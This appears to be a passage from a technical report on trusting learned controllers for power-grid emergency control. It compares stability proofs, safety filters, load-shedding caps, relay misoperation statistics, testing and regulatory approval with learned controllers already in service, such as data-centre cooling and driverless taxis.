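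Neural networks make such proofs harder because their response is not a fixed multiple of the input. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such a proof for a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. Their network sets how much extra power a wind turbine draws from its spinning rotor when the frequency falls. They used an optimiser to compute the best response to each of many simulated disturbances, then trained the network to imitate those responses. For the proof, they bounded each nonlinear element of the network between two straight lines and required the Lyapunov function to fall for every curve between those lines, which a standard solver can check. Training alternates between imitating the optimiser and adjusting the network to meet this requirement.

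In a preliminary test, a simpler linear controller trained only by imitation kept the frequency above its floor during the first dip, but the frequency then began to diverge. Adding a stability condition removed the problem. The depth of the first dip alone would not have revealed the instability.

The guarantee holds under these assumptions:

- The grid follows a linear model with four variables, so a disturbance twice as large has exactly twice the effect.
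- The inertia, the governor settings and the set of connected machines do not change.
- The wind turbine behaves as its simplified model predicts and can always deliver the power that the network requests.
- The nonlinear elements stay between their two lines.

The proven inequality also has no term for the disturbance. It shows that the frequency returns to normal from a displaced state, but not how far it falls before it recovers. Staying above the 59.5 Hz floor, on a 60 Hz grid, depends on how well the network imitates the optimiser, and Kamal and colleagues report that some runs dipped slightly below it. They suggest a more cautious floor and note that relays rarely react to such short dips.

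To test the controller outside the linear model, they simulated a 33-node microgrid in detail. After a sudden 0.75 MW imbalance, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. Like the evidence in the load-shedding studies, this result comes from a simulator. A load-shedding policy would be harder to cover with this method, because breakers open in steps and customers stay disconnected for the rest of the event.

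### From stability to limits

Operators care about limits as well as about the eventual return to normal. A control barrier function deals with limits directly. It is a quantity h that is positive inside the limits and zero at their edge. For a frequency limit of 0.5 Hz either way, h = 0.5² − x², where x is the deviation in Hz. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

With α equal to 1 per second, a deviation of 0.1 Hz may grow at up to 1.2 Hz per second, a deviation of 0.4 Hz may grow at up to about 0.11 Hz per second, and a deviation at the edge may not grow at all. This condition applies to every command in operation, whereas the barrier in the 2021 reward affects only training. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies the condition.

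In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) built such a filter and then used reachability analysis to try to prove that it works. This method computes a region that contains every path the grid could take from a set of starting states and disturbances, so if the region stays inside the limits, every path does too.

On the 39-bus model, they proved that the frequency stays within its limits for 2.5 seconds while all loads rise smoothly by 2%, allowing for a small forecast error. The frequency moves by at most 0.1 Hz during this rise. They could prove nothing for the loss of a generator on a smaller model. By their figures, the filter reduced the dip in that case from about 0.66 Hz to about 0.62 Hz, which is still past the 0.5 Hz limit. It could not reduce the dip further because it could adjust the generators only within set bounds.

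The filter's best result came in another case without a guarantee. In a simulation where loads rose by 20% over two seconds, the grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter. With it, the grid survived the full 3.8-second run, though some voltages went outside their limits. A filter can therefore be useful where its proof does not hold, but the evidence for that comes from simulation.

Grid size is another obstacle. A trial of the method on a 140-bus model did not finish in practical time. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025), a survey of safe learning methods, lists scaling to large grids as an open problem, along with uncertainty and integration with existing equipment.

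A guarantee can also limit how badly a safety limit is violated. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) designed a filter for single inverters that uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. They derive bounds on how far the frequency could overshoot its limit, given measurement errors and changing load, and analyse what happens when inverters run out of spare power. Such bounds suit an emergency better than a guarantee that fails completely when one condition is not met. But their design model assumes that the inverters stay synchronised with the grid.

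### Simulating an action before allowing it

*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that grid operators may be unable to verify every manufacturer's controller, and that manufacturers may refuse to share the details of theirs. A trusted safety filter could let an operator accept a controller without understanding it.

The most direct filter simulates the proposed action and blocks it if the result looks bad. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tried this in Grid2Op, the simulator behind the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions. The filter simulates one step ahead and replaces the action with "do nothing" if any line would carry more than 98% of its rating.

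| Test | Controller | Steps survived, of 200 | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced line outage | Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Policy alone | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

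On the small grid, the filter tripled the time that the ordinary policy survived. It did not keep the lines within their ratings, although Malik describes that limit as hard. The two-level policy, which chooses broad goals before single actions, lasted the full run, and the filter blocked hardly any of its actions, so the policy itself probably explains most of that result. On the large grid, every version survived, so that test provides little evidence about the filter. The preprint still contains a drafting note about missing figures, which is a reason to treat its numbers with some caution.

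The filter also checks only line loading, which matters over minutes. An emergency filter would have to simulate frequency, voltage and generator motion several seconds ahead. Huang and colleagues' 2019 training run gives a rough idea of how long this would take. Each step of a tenth of a second took about 0.06 seconds to compute, including learning time. At that speed, simulating four seconds on a 39-bus grid takes about 2.5 seconds. In that time the policy would have made 25 decisions, and after a 10% loss of generation the frequency would already have fallen below 49 Hz.

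Faster computers and simpler models would shorten the check, though a real transmission grid has thousands of buses. Looking less far ahead would also shorten it, but would miss slow consequences. A voltage that looks acceptable a tenth of a second after an action may still be too low four seconds later because air conditioners have stalled.

Barrier filters check a formula instead of running long simulations. On the 39-bus model, Albustami and colleagues' filter averaged up to 15 milliseconds per step, with peaks of 87 milliseconds, against a time budget of 20. Those times would fit a policy that acts every tenth of a second, but the peaks came during the most nonlinear part of the disturbance, when a late answer would do the most harm.

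### No action that is always safe

A safety filter that blocks an action has to put another in its place. For many machines this is easy, because a robot arm can stop and a car can brake. On a grid that is already failing, doing nothing can let the failure continue. In Malik's outage test, the filter could block a harmful action, but "do nothing" did not relieve a line that was already overloaded.

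Disconnecting as many customers as possible would stop the fall in frequency after a large loss of generation, but it would speed up a cascade driven by high voltage. Freezing the policy's last command is no better, since conditions change within a second. A filter can also cause a collapse by itself if its model underestimates how many motors have stalled. It may then predict that the voltage will recover on its own, and therefore block the load shedding that the grid needs.

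*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes filters from run-time assurance, which monitors a learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when the controller leaves the conditions it was approved for. Run-time assurance therefore needs a backup and a rule for switching, not just an alarm. In their review *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers most often use model predictive control as the backup, but that method was too slow for load shedding in the 2019 experiment.

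Today's relays, the obvious alternative, would have been the wrong backup in Spain. A switching rule would therefore have to identify the kind of event in time for the backup to work, which was also the difficulty with HADREC's hybrid control.

A filter may also fail together with the policy it checks. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the example of a filter that uses the same corrupted camera images as the planner. On a grid, the policy and the filter would probably share voltage readings and a planning model. If that model was based on the written rules, neither would have accounted for the early disconnections in Spain.

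### Which assumptions a cascade breaks

| Assumption | Where it matters | What a severe cascade does |
|---|---|---|
| The set of connected equipment stays fixed | Kamal and colleagues' proof; Albustami and colleagues' theory, which holds between switching events | Each disconnection changes the network, and often the inertia |
| The grid starts inside its limits | Albustami and colleagues' filter | A fault can push voltages outside them before emergency control begins |
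| The disturbance has a known maximum size | Albustami and colleagues' proof | One loss triggers others, and the total keeps growing |
| The controller has enough power to correct the problem | Stability proofs and barrier filters | In Spain the grid needed equipment to absorb reactive power, which load shedding does not provide |
| Inverters stay synchronised with the grid | Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's design model | Plants disconnected in both Spain and India |
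| The measurements show the true state | Every filter | Nobody could see the rooftop solar panels in Spain |

The first two assumptions are the most likely to fail. A cascade is a series of switching events, and many emergencies begin with a voltage that is already too low. Albustami and colleagues say their theorem does not cover recovery from outside the limits, and they left out buses whose voltage started there.

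Proving safety again after each disconnection would be too slow, because the proof for 2.5 seconds took about eight minutes, roughly 200 times as long as the event. If engineers prepared proofs in advance instead, a grid with 1,000 lines would require them to cover about 500,000 ways to lose two lines and 166 million ways to lose three. At eight minutes each, the pairs would take 7.6 years on one machine and the triples about 2,500 years, even if a proof for such a large grid took no longer than one for 39 buses.

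### What a cap on load shedding still buys

Some guarantees still hold during a cascade because they concern the controller, not the grid. A simple program between the policy and the breakers can count the load already disconnected and refuse any command that would exceed a fixed total. Engineers can test that program exhaustively, and its limit holds even if every model of the grid is wrong. The limit has to apply to the total, because a policy that can shed at most 20% of a bus's load at a time, like the one Vu and colleagues used, can still disconnect all of it in five steps.

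Suppose the cap is 5% of national load. With the 4-second inertia constant from the earlier example, wrongly disconnecting that much load would make the frequency rise at about 0.3 Hz per second before anything responds. Many customers would lose power for no reason, but the grid would probably survive, because 5% is about the largest imbalance that the European defence plan should handle well, according to ENTSO-E's study.

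The capped policy can still help in a real shortage. Suppose the grid loses 10% of its generation and the policy sheds its 5% of load at once. The remaining shortfall lowers the frequency to 49 Hz after 3.2 seconds, and the first step of the relays then disconnects another 5%, which restores the balance. Together they shed 10% of the load, compared with 13% if the policy fails to act and the relays work alone. Engineers would have to choose the policy's customers from outside the relays' list, or some of the load the relays are meant to shed would already be disconnected.

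The benefit is modest, and a larger cap would increase it but also increase the harm from a false action. A cap also doesn't stop a policy from shedding load in the wrong kind of event. Engineers could add a rule that blocks shedding while the voltage is above normal, which would have stopped some of the shedding in Spain. But a grid can be short of power and have high voltage at the same time, and the rule might then block a necessary action. Whether to include the rule depends on which events the engineers expect.

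## The service record of today's automatic schemes

A capped policy depends on the relays behind it, and any case for replacing those relays depends on how often they fail. Under-frequency relays and remedial action schemes face the same rare events that a learned policy would. Engineers came to trust them because each scheme does a limited job that a person can describe, and because relays built in the same way act thousands of times a year on ordinary faults. Nobody proved them by counting successes in near-blackouts, and their performance in severe events is much less certain.

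### What owners have reported

Complaints about remedial action schemes began soon after the schemes came into wide use. *An operations view of special protection systems* (Nielsen, Coultes and colleagues, 1988) collects four short notes in which people who ran large grids said that the spread of such schemes had made operation much more complex. One note dealt with poor documentation and another with the need for redundant equipment.

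IEEE and CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, then asked designers and operators around the world how reliably their schemes performed, what reliability criteria they had used, and how they had analysed the design. The survey covered more than 100 schemes, according to *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes* (Madani, Novosel and colleagues, 2008). A scheme can fail to detect the condition it was built for, or detect it and fail to act. Anderson and LeReverend (1996), who reported the survey results in *Industry experience with special protection schemes*, warn that either failure can lead to very serious and costly disturbances. *IEEE PSRC Report on Global Industry Experiences With System Integrity Protection Schemes* (Madani, Novosel and colleagues, 2010) summarises a second worldwide survey.

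Pooled results from a hundred schemes are weak evidence about any one of them. A scheme that trips a single generator several times a year contributes many demands to the total, while a scheme meant to save a whole region may contribute none. Owners also judge their own schemes, so they can report a failure to act only if they notice that the scheme should have acted.

Few schemes are intended for the worst events. Vaiman, Hines and colleagues (2013), writing for an IEEE task force on cascading failures, counted more than 190 remedial action schemes in the western North American grid. About 62% protected a local area, where a failure would interrupt less than 300 MW of load. Only 7%, or roughly 13 schemes, were safety nets against extensive cascades or complete collapse. Even if the other 180 or so had a good service record, it would mostly cover milder events.

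Owners have also not usually calculated how likely a scheme is to fail. *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the five Nordic transmission operators, two Swedish regional network companies and two industrial firms. Few carried out any probabilistic risk assessment before installing a scheme, and only the Danish operator reported a cost-benefit analysis. An operator who required a proven failure probability for a learned policy would therefore be setting a requirement that most existing schemes never had to meet.

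Operators often install a scheme so that they can send more power over existing lines than would otherwise be safe. Calvo, Tindemans and Strbac point out in *Incorporating failures of System Protection Schemes into power system operation* that this reliance can expose the network to blackouts if the scheme does not respond as designed. If a learned policy did well for some years, its owner would likewise be tempted to load the lines more heavily, and the policy's first failure would then do more damage than a failure in its first year.

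### What misoperation rates measure

Regulators do collect regular statistics on protective relays. In North America the usual measure is

misoperation rate = misoperations / all protection system operations

and ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that NERC calculates it every year for each region. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in the western grid, gives a recent quarterly figure in its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). In the last three months of 2025 there were 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, a rate of 4.3%. The annual rate had fallen from 6.08% in 2018 to 5.08% in 2022, according to WECC's *2022 Protection Systems Performance Report* (2023). In the region that the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) oversees, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, as Bernhagen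 writes in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

So protection, which people hold up as the trusted alternative, acts wrongly roughly once in every 20 operations. Most of these errors are unnecessary trips, which are less harmful than failures to trip. They made up 79 of the 81 western misoperations in 2022 that came from wrong settings, logic or design. Engineers deliberately lean towards tripping because a short circuit that stays connected can destroy equipment and endanger the rest of the grid.

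Norwegian statistics separate the two kinds of error. Kjølle, Aabø and Hjartsjø, in *Fault Statistics as a Basis for Designing Cost-Effective Protection and Control Solutions*, use two measures:

dependability = correct / (correct + missed)

security = correct / (correct + unwanted)

In 1999 and 2000, the protection on Norway's high-voltage transformers operated correctly 197 times, operated unnecessarily 101 times and failed to operate 4 times. It acted in about 98% of the cases that required it (its dependability), and 66% of its operations were correct (its security). Combining both kinds of error into a single misoperation rate of 35% would have hidden how rarely the protection failed to act when needed.

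Load shedding also needs both figures, but the consequences of each error are different. An unwanted trip of one transformer often has no effect on customers, while unwanted load shedding always cuts somebody off. A missed action can black out the whole grid. Malmer and colleagues cite literature and the engineering firm DNV to support the view that failure to operate is generally the worse error in an emergency scheme.

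The published rates are weak evidence of how often either error occurs in a severe event, because most of the operations they count are responses to ordinary faults, such as lightning striking one line. The relay that clears such a fault acts locally, and neighbouring relays can back it up. WECC notes that the rate does not account for the severity of a misoperation. In *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013), NERC staff and industry specialists recommended analysing misoperations of remedial action schemes separately from those of ordinary relays.

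On 13 November 2025, in the quarter with the 4.3% misoperation rate, operators opened a 500 kV line in Wyoming as planned, while five 230 kV lines and a direct-current link were already out for planned work. The frequency of the whole western grid then fell to 59.75 Hz, and *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (Park, 2026) calls the rate of change unprecedented. *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that about 250,000 customers lost power across parts of three states. WECC's dashboard still showed the quarter's misoperation rate as green, although the outage turned several other indicators red. Ten more misoperations during the event would have raised the rate only to 5.1%.

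Some of what went wrong in Wyoming could not have appeared in the rate, which counts relay misoperations and not warnings that operators never see. WECC's investigation, also titled *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance*, found that a program for simulating possible equipment failures did not have its alarms enabled, and that incorrect parameters were masking its results.

A study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory quotes NERC's judgement that relay misoperations have worsened most cascading outages. The effect of these errors depends on the scheme's design. If 200 under-frequency relays each fail 5% of the time, independently and with equal loads behind them, together they will shed about 95% of the planned load, and very rarely less than 90%. In a central scheme whose signal has to pass through five devices, each with the same 5% failure probability, the whole action succeeds only 77% of the time,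 so designers duplicate the devices. A learned policy that computes every command in one neural network is like the central scheme, because one failure can spoil the whole action. Duplicating the computer doesn't help if both copies have learned the same mistake.

### How schemes did in severe events

In Britain in 2008, two large generators tripped within two minutes, a larger loss than the grid was prepared for, and then two more units tripped. Small generators on local networks also dropped out. The frequency fell to 48.795 Hz before load shedding stopped it, and supply returned to customers within 20 to 40 minutes. Vaiman and colleagues list the event as a success, although the relays disconnected only 1.5% of demand instead of the expected 6.5%, a shortfall they attribute to relay accuracy. The frequency fell only 0.005 Hz below Britain's first load-shedding threshold of 48.8 Hz, so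 a relay that read slightly high would not have tripped.

An engineer could count this event as a success or a failure. The grid survived with fewer customers disconnected than planned, but the scheme delivered less than a quarter of its first step. If the frequency had kept falling, the other relays would probably have acted a moment later. Anyone comparing a learned policy with existing schemes has to decide beforehand whether a partial response like this counts as a failure.

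Load shedding also helped in November 2006, when the grid of Continental Europe split into three parts. In the two parts short of power, the frequency returned to normal within 20 minutes. The third had too much generation, and wind farms that had tripped reconnected without instruction, which pushed the frequency higher still. Load shedding could not correct this.

Automatic schemes worsened the 2011 blackout of the US Pacific Southwest even though they operated as designed. One scheme protected a transformer on what had been the only connection between two networks. Nobody updated it after a second connection entered service, so it acted on an outdated assumption. Another scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear power station, was designed to open five 230 kV lines if they stayed overloaded. When it did, it cut the last path carrying power into San Diego. The station's generators also tripped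 unexpectedly, because the scheme was poorly coordinated with the generators' own protection. About 2.7 million customers lost power.

The largest failure that Vaiman and colleagues list is the Indian blackout of 2012. Heavily loaded lines between regions tripped, the grid split up, and three regional grids collapsed completely. Under-frequency load shedding gave too little relief to prevent the collapse.

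Load shedding can fail even in the power shortages it is meant for. It worked in Britain in 2008 and seems to have helped in India in 2026, but it did not work in India in 2012, and in Iberia it worsened an overvoltage. Fixed schemes also do badly when the grid has changed since engineers chose the settings. These events are too few and too selective a sample to give a failure rate.

### What engineers can test on a live grid

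Much of the trust in existing schemes comes from tests that do not need an emergency.

| Test | What engineers do | What they learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal injection | Feed a relay a false reading, such as a falling frequency | Whether it trips at its set value and after its set delay | Whether the value suits the grid |
| Functional test | Send a scheme the signals of a predefined condition and follow its commands, often one section at a time | Whether the wiring, communications and logic work | Whether the action would stabilise the grid |
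| Staged fault | Put a real short circuit on a line at a quiet time | Whether nearby relays clear it, and how well models match the recordings | What happens under heavy load with several failures at once |
| Brake insertion | Switch on a large braking resistor for a moment | How oscillations die away across the grid | How the grid behaves after a much larger shock |
| Planned islanding | Separate part of the grid after matching its generation to its load | Whether that part can hold its own frequency and voltage | How it copes with a sudden, unbalanced split |

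The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the US Northwest, has tested how the western grid responds to a disturbance by switching on a 1,400 MW braking resistor for about half a second. The disturbance is known and harmless, and engineers can compare the grid's response with their simulations. The test does not bring the grid near the point where motors stall or solar plants disconnect.

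In the largest recent planned islanding, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grid on 8 February 2025, ran on their own for about a day and joined the grid of Continental Europe on 9 February. Their operators tested control of frequency and voltage during that time, and customers kept their supply. This showed that three small countries could balance a grid together after years of preparation. The operators did not test whether load shedding would stop a collapse, since no responsible operator would provoke one to find out.

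Testing can itself cause errors. About half of the unwanted operations in the Norwegian statistics came from people operating, testing or setting the equipment. In the western grid, 10 of the 53 misoperations at the end of 2025 were "as-left" errors, in which someone left equipment in the wrong state after working on it.

Engineers could run most of these tests on a learned policy. They could install the controller in a substation with its outputs disconnected, feed it stored sets of readings, and check that each command matches the one the same network gave in the laboratory. This would catch swapped cables, wrong units, slow communications and an outdated version of the network. Madani, Novosel and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a scheme for rare events needs an automated plan that verifies its inputs, logic and outputs. For a neural network, engineers can verify the inputs and outputs well,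 but not the logic, because there are far too many possible combinations of readings to test.

### What shadow operation would show

In shadow operation, a controller reads live measurements and records what it would have done, but its commands don't reach the breakers. This would be a natural next step for a policy that has only run in simulators, and it would teach engineers some things that no simulator can show. They would learn how often readings arrive late or go missing, how often live readings fall outside the range of the training data, and whether the policy would trigger unnecessary action during ordinary faults and line switching. They could also see whether its suggestions become stranger as the grid changes, which would be an early sign of distribution shift.

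Nearly all the data would come from quiet periods, when a policy that could never act would also have a perfect record. A single grid might go several years without a large disturbance.

Even then, the record would show little about how the policy would act in real use beyond its first command. Suppose that a short circuit leaves the voltage low and the policy from the 2019 load-shedding experiment commands the disconnection of 20% of the load at one bus. The command is not carried out, so a tenth of a second later the voltage is still low and the load is still fully connected. The policy takes both readings as inputs, so it will probably command more shedding. After five steps, the logged commands could add up to the entire load at the bus, when in real use the policy might have stopped after the first step because the voltage had started to recover.

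Like recordings of past disturbances, the live readings don't show the effect of the policy's action. Engineers can observe the outcome of its choice only in events where it would have done the same as the relays at the same moment, and there it would have added nothing. For all other events, they have to simulate the outcome, using the live readings as a realistic starting point.

Shadow operation is a weaker test for an emergency policy than for software in many other fields. A program that reads medical scans in the background doesn't change the disease, so doctors can later check its answers against the diagnosis. An emergency policy's actions would change how the grid behaves, so a record made without them doesn't directly show whether they would have worked.

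An operator could go a little further than shadow operation by letting the policy act within a small cap. Its effects would then be real and measurable, although the effect of a small action in a large event may be hard to distinguish from everything else on the recordings. Moving to full authority would still mean trusting the policy with larger actions than it had ever taken on the real grid.

### The rules for approval

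North American rules for remedial action schemes were weak for a long time. According to NERC's 2013 assessment, three of the six relevant standards were not mandatory or enforceable because they left the details to regional bodies. Their replacement, PRC-012-2, has applied in the United States since January 2021. Before a new scheme enters service, its owner must submit the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, which oversees grid operation across a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve any problems it finds. A planning body re-evaluates the scheme at least every five years. The owner must analyse each operation, and each failure to operate when expected, within 120 days. It must also test the scheme at least every six years, or every twelve if the scheme's possible impact is small.

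The reviewers also ask what happens if a part breaks, which they can answer by examining each part. Vaiman and colleagues describe an example from Texas, where the grid operator's own review had to establish that the failure of a single component would not lead to cascading outages. Reviewers could examine a learned policy's computer, measurements and communication links in the same way, but this would not cover an unsuitable response to an unusual event, because that is not a component failure.

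Only schemes that meet the definition of a remedial action scheme have to go through this review. The definition in force in 2013 excluded all under-frequency and under-voltage load shedding. NERC's current definition excludes such load shedding only if it consists entirely of distributed relays, so a learned policy that coordinates shedding across many substations would probably count as a remedial action scheme. Retraining the policy would also change its logic, and PRC-012-2 requires a new review for logic changes that go beyond correcting errors. The standard doesn't forbid neural networks or set a failure probability for them, so reviewers would have to judge for themselves whether the owner's simulations were enough.

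IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, does set numerical targets. For a system called on no more than once a year, the lowest of its four safety integrity levels requires a failure probability of 1% to 10% per demand, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The 10% limit corresponds to the 29 demands without a failure discussed earlier. The standard also rates artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended at the second level and above. Grid rules don't generally require these levels for load shedding, but a manufacturer that wanted to claim the second level or higher for a learned policy would have to address this rating.

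Newer guidance is more open to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. A neural network with hundreds of inputs would probably fall in the second class at best. The report also suggests surrounding an AI component with conventional supervision, and a cap on load shedding would be one example. Its guidance is not binding.

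The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The recitals describe such components as systems that directly protect critical infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, which fits a scheme that acts only in an emergency. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, and show appropriate accuracy and robustness. For this category, they can generally assess their own compliance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

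The Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, including by stopping it. Nobody can do this during an event that lasts four seconds. The requirement takes into account the system's level of autonomy and its context, so a regulator might consider it enough that operators can switch the policy off between events and hand control back to the relays. That would protect against a policy that has started to behave oddly on quiet days, but not against a bad decision in the first seconds of a cascade.

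### Fixed schemes as the baseline

Supporters of learned policies can argue from this record that the policies should be compared with relays as they actually perform. Relays misoperate in about 5% of cases, Britain's relays shed only a quarter of the planned load, and the scheme at San Onofre blacked out the city the plant supplied. If a learned policy failed less often, requiring it to be nearly perfect would keep a worse system in place.

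This is the earlier argument for a lower standard, and it still lacks a failure rate for existing schemes in severe events, since the 5% figure is for ordinary faults. At present, the difference between existing schemes and learned policies is what engineers can do before and after a failure.

The scheme that protected the transformer still assumed a single connection after a second had opened. An engineer who reads the rule can see this mistake, correct it, and look for other schemes with the same assumption.

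Engineers can also list the ways a relay goes wrong. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, name hardware failures, bad electrical connections, incorrect settings, unsuitable designs and operator errors. Each has its own remedy, and owners apply the remedies one at a time. In the western grid, misoperations from wrong settings, logic or design fell from 95 in 2018 to 81 in 2022. Correcting one relay leaves the others unchanged, but retraining a neural network to fix one error may also change how it responds in other situations.

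In 2022, 18 of the 206 western misoperations had no known cause. These worry WECC because it is hard to plan a correction without knowing the cause, and the equipment may fail again under similar conditions. If a learned policy made a bad decision, its owner would know the exact inputs and output, but often could not explain the error beyond saying that the neural network gave the wrong answer. Most of the policy's failures could therefore end up in the unknown-cause category, which relay engineers try to keep small.

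Readable logic becomes less of an advantage as schemes multiply, because a person can read every rule and still not know what the schemes will do together. Statnett, the Norwegian operator, has hundreds of schemes and changes their settings about 2,000 times a year, largely by arming and disarming them by hand. Ten schemes that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and nobody studies them all. Malmer and colleagues found operators worried about unknown interactions, and suggest that some may hesitate to remove a poorly understood scheme in case it does something vital. Finland's operator was dismantling one that no longer suited its grid.

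New technology has not always reduced errors. In Norway in 1999 and 2000, about 10% of responses were incorrect for both older and digital distance relays, which protect power lines. The digital relays had fewer unwanted operations but missed more faults, and their recorded failures happened mostly because people set or operated them wrongly. Kjølle and colleagues expected this to improve with experience, which relay engineers could gain quickly from hundreds of ordinary faults a year.

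Statnett wants to solve the problem of its manual changes by automating them, and a learned program would be easier to justify for this task. It could propose which schemes to arm for the next day, choosing only among settings that engineers had already studied. An operator would have hours to reject a proposal, and the relays would still follow rules that anyone can read.

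## Learned controllers already in service, compared with emergency control

Learned controllers already set the cooling in data centres, adjust the burners of coal-fired power stations and drive several thousand taxis. Their owners had to find reasons to trust them, and a grid operator can ask whether the same kind of evidence is available for emergency control. Comparing these uses with emergency control also tests the claim that it is the hardest case for trusting learned policies. So does comparing it with shutting down nuclear reactors and shooting down missiles, two jobs that engineers mostly leave to simpler logic and to people.

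### Cooling plants, boilers and turbines

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists publicly known uses of reinforcement learning in energy systems. The best known is the cooling of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, a program from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict the effect of different cooling settings. It picks the settings that use the least energy within the safety limits, and the local control system checks them before applying them. In later live experiments on commercial cooling systems, learned control cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS cut annual electricity use by nearly 12% in a pilot at small data centres.

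A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year at one site. Engineers can see the effect of a poor decision in the temperature readings, usually with time to correct it. They can also run the old and new controllers in alternate weeks and compare the energy bills.

DeepThermal, a controller for coal-fired power stations, has run at four large stations in China. It learned from one to two years of the stations' operating records, which covered more than 800 sensors and about 100 adjustable settings. In trials of 60 to 90 minutes at three levels of output, the largest gains in combustion efficiency were 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%. Engineers could detect such small gains because a boiler runs steadily enough to compare before and after. The records were enough to learn from because the task was to improve slightly on what the stations did every day. A grid operator's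 records are just as long, but contain hardly any emergencies.

In 2019 Dubai's electricity and water utility and Siemens Energy developed a program that tunes gas turbines to lower their emissions, and it has gone into service on four of them. The program learned with the help of a simulated copy of the turbine. Emergency control also relies on simulators, but the engineers in Dubai could check their simulation against a running turbine on any working day.

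Su and colleagues describe the uses so far as low-risk and small in scale, and they list emergency control among the tasks for which reinforcement learning is unsuitable at present. One reason they give is delay, since some emergency actions have to follow within 100 to 300 milliseconds. This applies to methods that solve an optimisation problem before each action, but it is a weak objection to a plain neural network like the 2019 load-shedding policy, which decides much faster. Their much stronger reason is that training can't cover every fault, and historical data on extreme events are too scarce to fill the gaps. The Spanish cascade supports this second reason.

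### Policies for transmission grids

None of the cases that Su and colleagues describe involves control of a transmission grid, though several Chinese projects have worked towards it. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Grid Mind, a program that keeps voltages within limits during normal operation and after changes to the network. The team tested it on tens of thousands of scenarios, all on a simulated 14-bus grid.

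Later work used data from much larger grids. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a policy that relieves overloaded lines by adjusting power stations across a wide area. If lines remain overloaded, further policies move load between local substations. The researchers tested it on planning cases from the grid company of Zhejiang province.

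*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to emergency control. Its policies correct the frequency mainly by changing the output of power stations, and they shed load only when necessary. On operating data from the East China Grid, one of the most heavily loaded regional grids in the world, they made each decision in under 20 milliseconds. Three of the trained policies solved every frequency problem in the test, but they left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases respectively.

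All these results come from stored cases. An operator could go further with the slower kind of control by having a program suggest changes and an engineer approve each one, much as the local system checks the settings from DeepMind's cooling program.

*RL2Grid* (2025), by Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, is a simulated benchmark for slow grid control, designed with operators including RTE in France and 50Hertz in Germany. A program typically has to keep a simulated grid running for a month, with one action every five minutes, which is 3,000 times slower than the load-shedding policy. Even so, Marchesini and colleagues report that existing methods struggle with uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini add that operators find it hard to trust neural networks they cannot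 interpret. The researchers hope to explain a decision by showing which change in the readings would have altered it. An engineer with five minutes could use such an explanation, but in an emergency it would arrive after the event.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have the highest stakes of any learned controllers in wide public use, since a bad decision can kill someone within a second. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

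By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes over this distance with those that average human drivers would have had on similar streets.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
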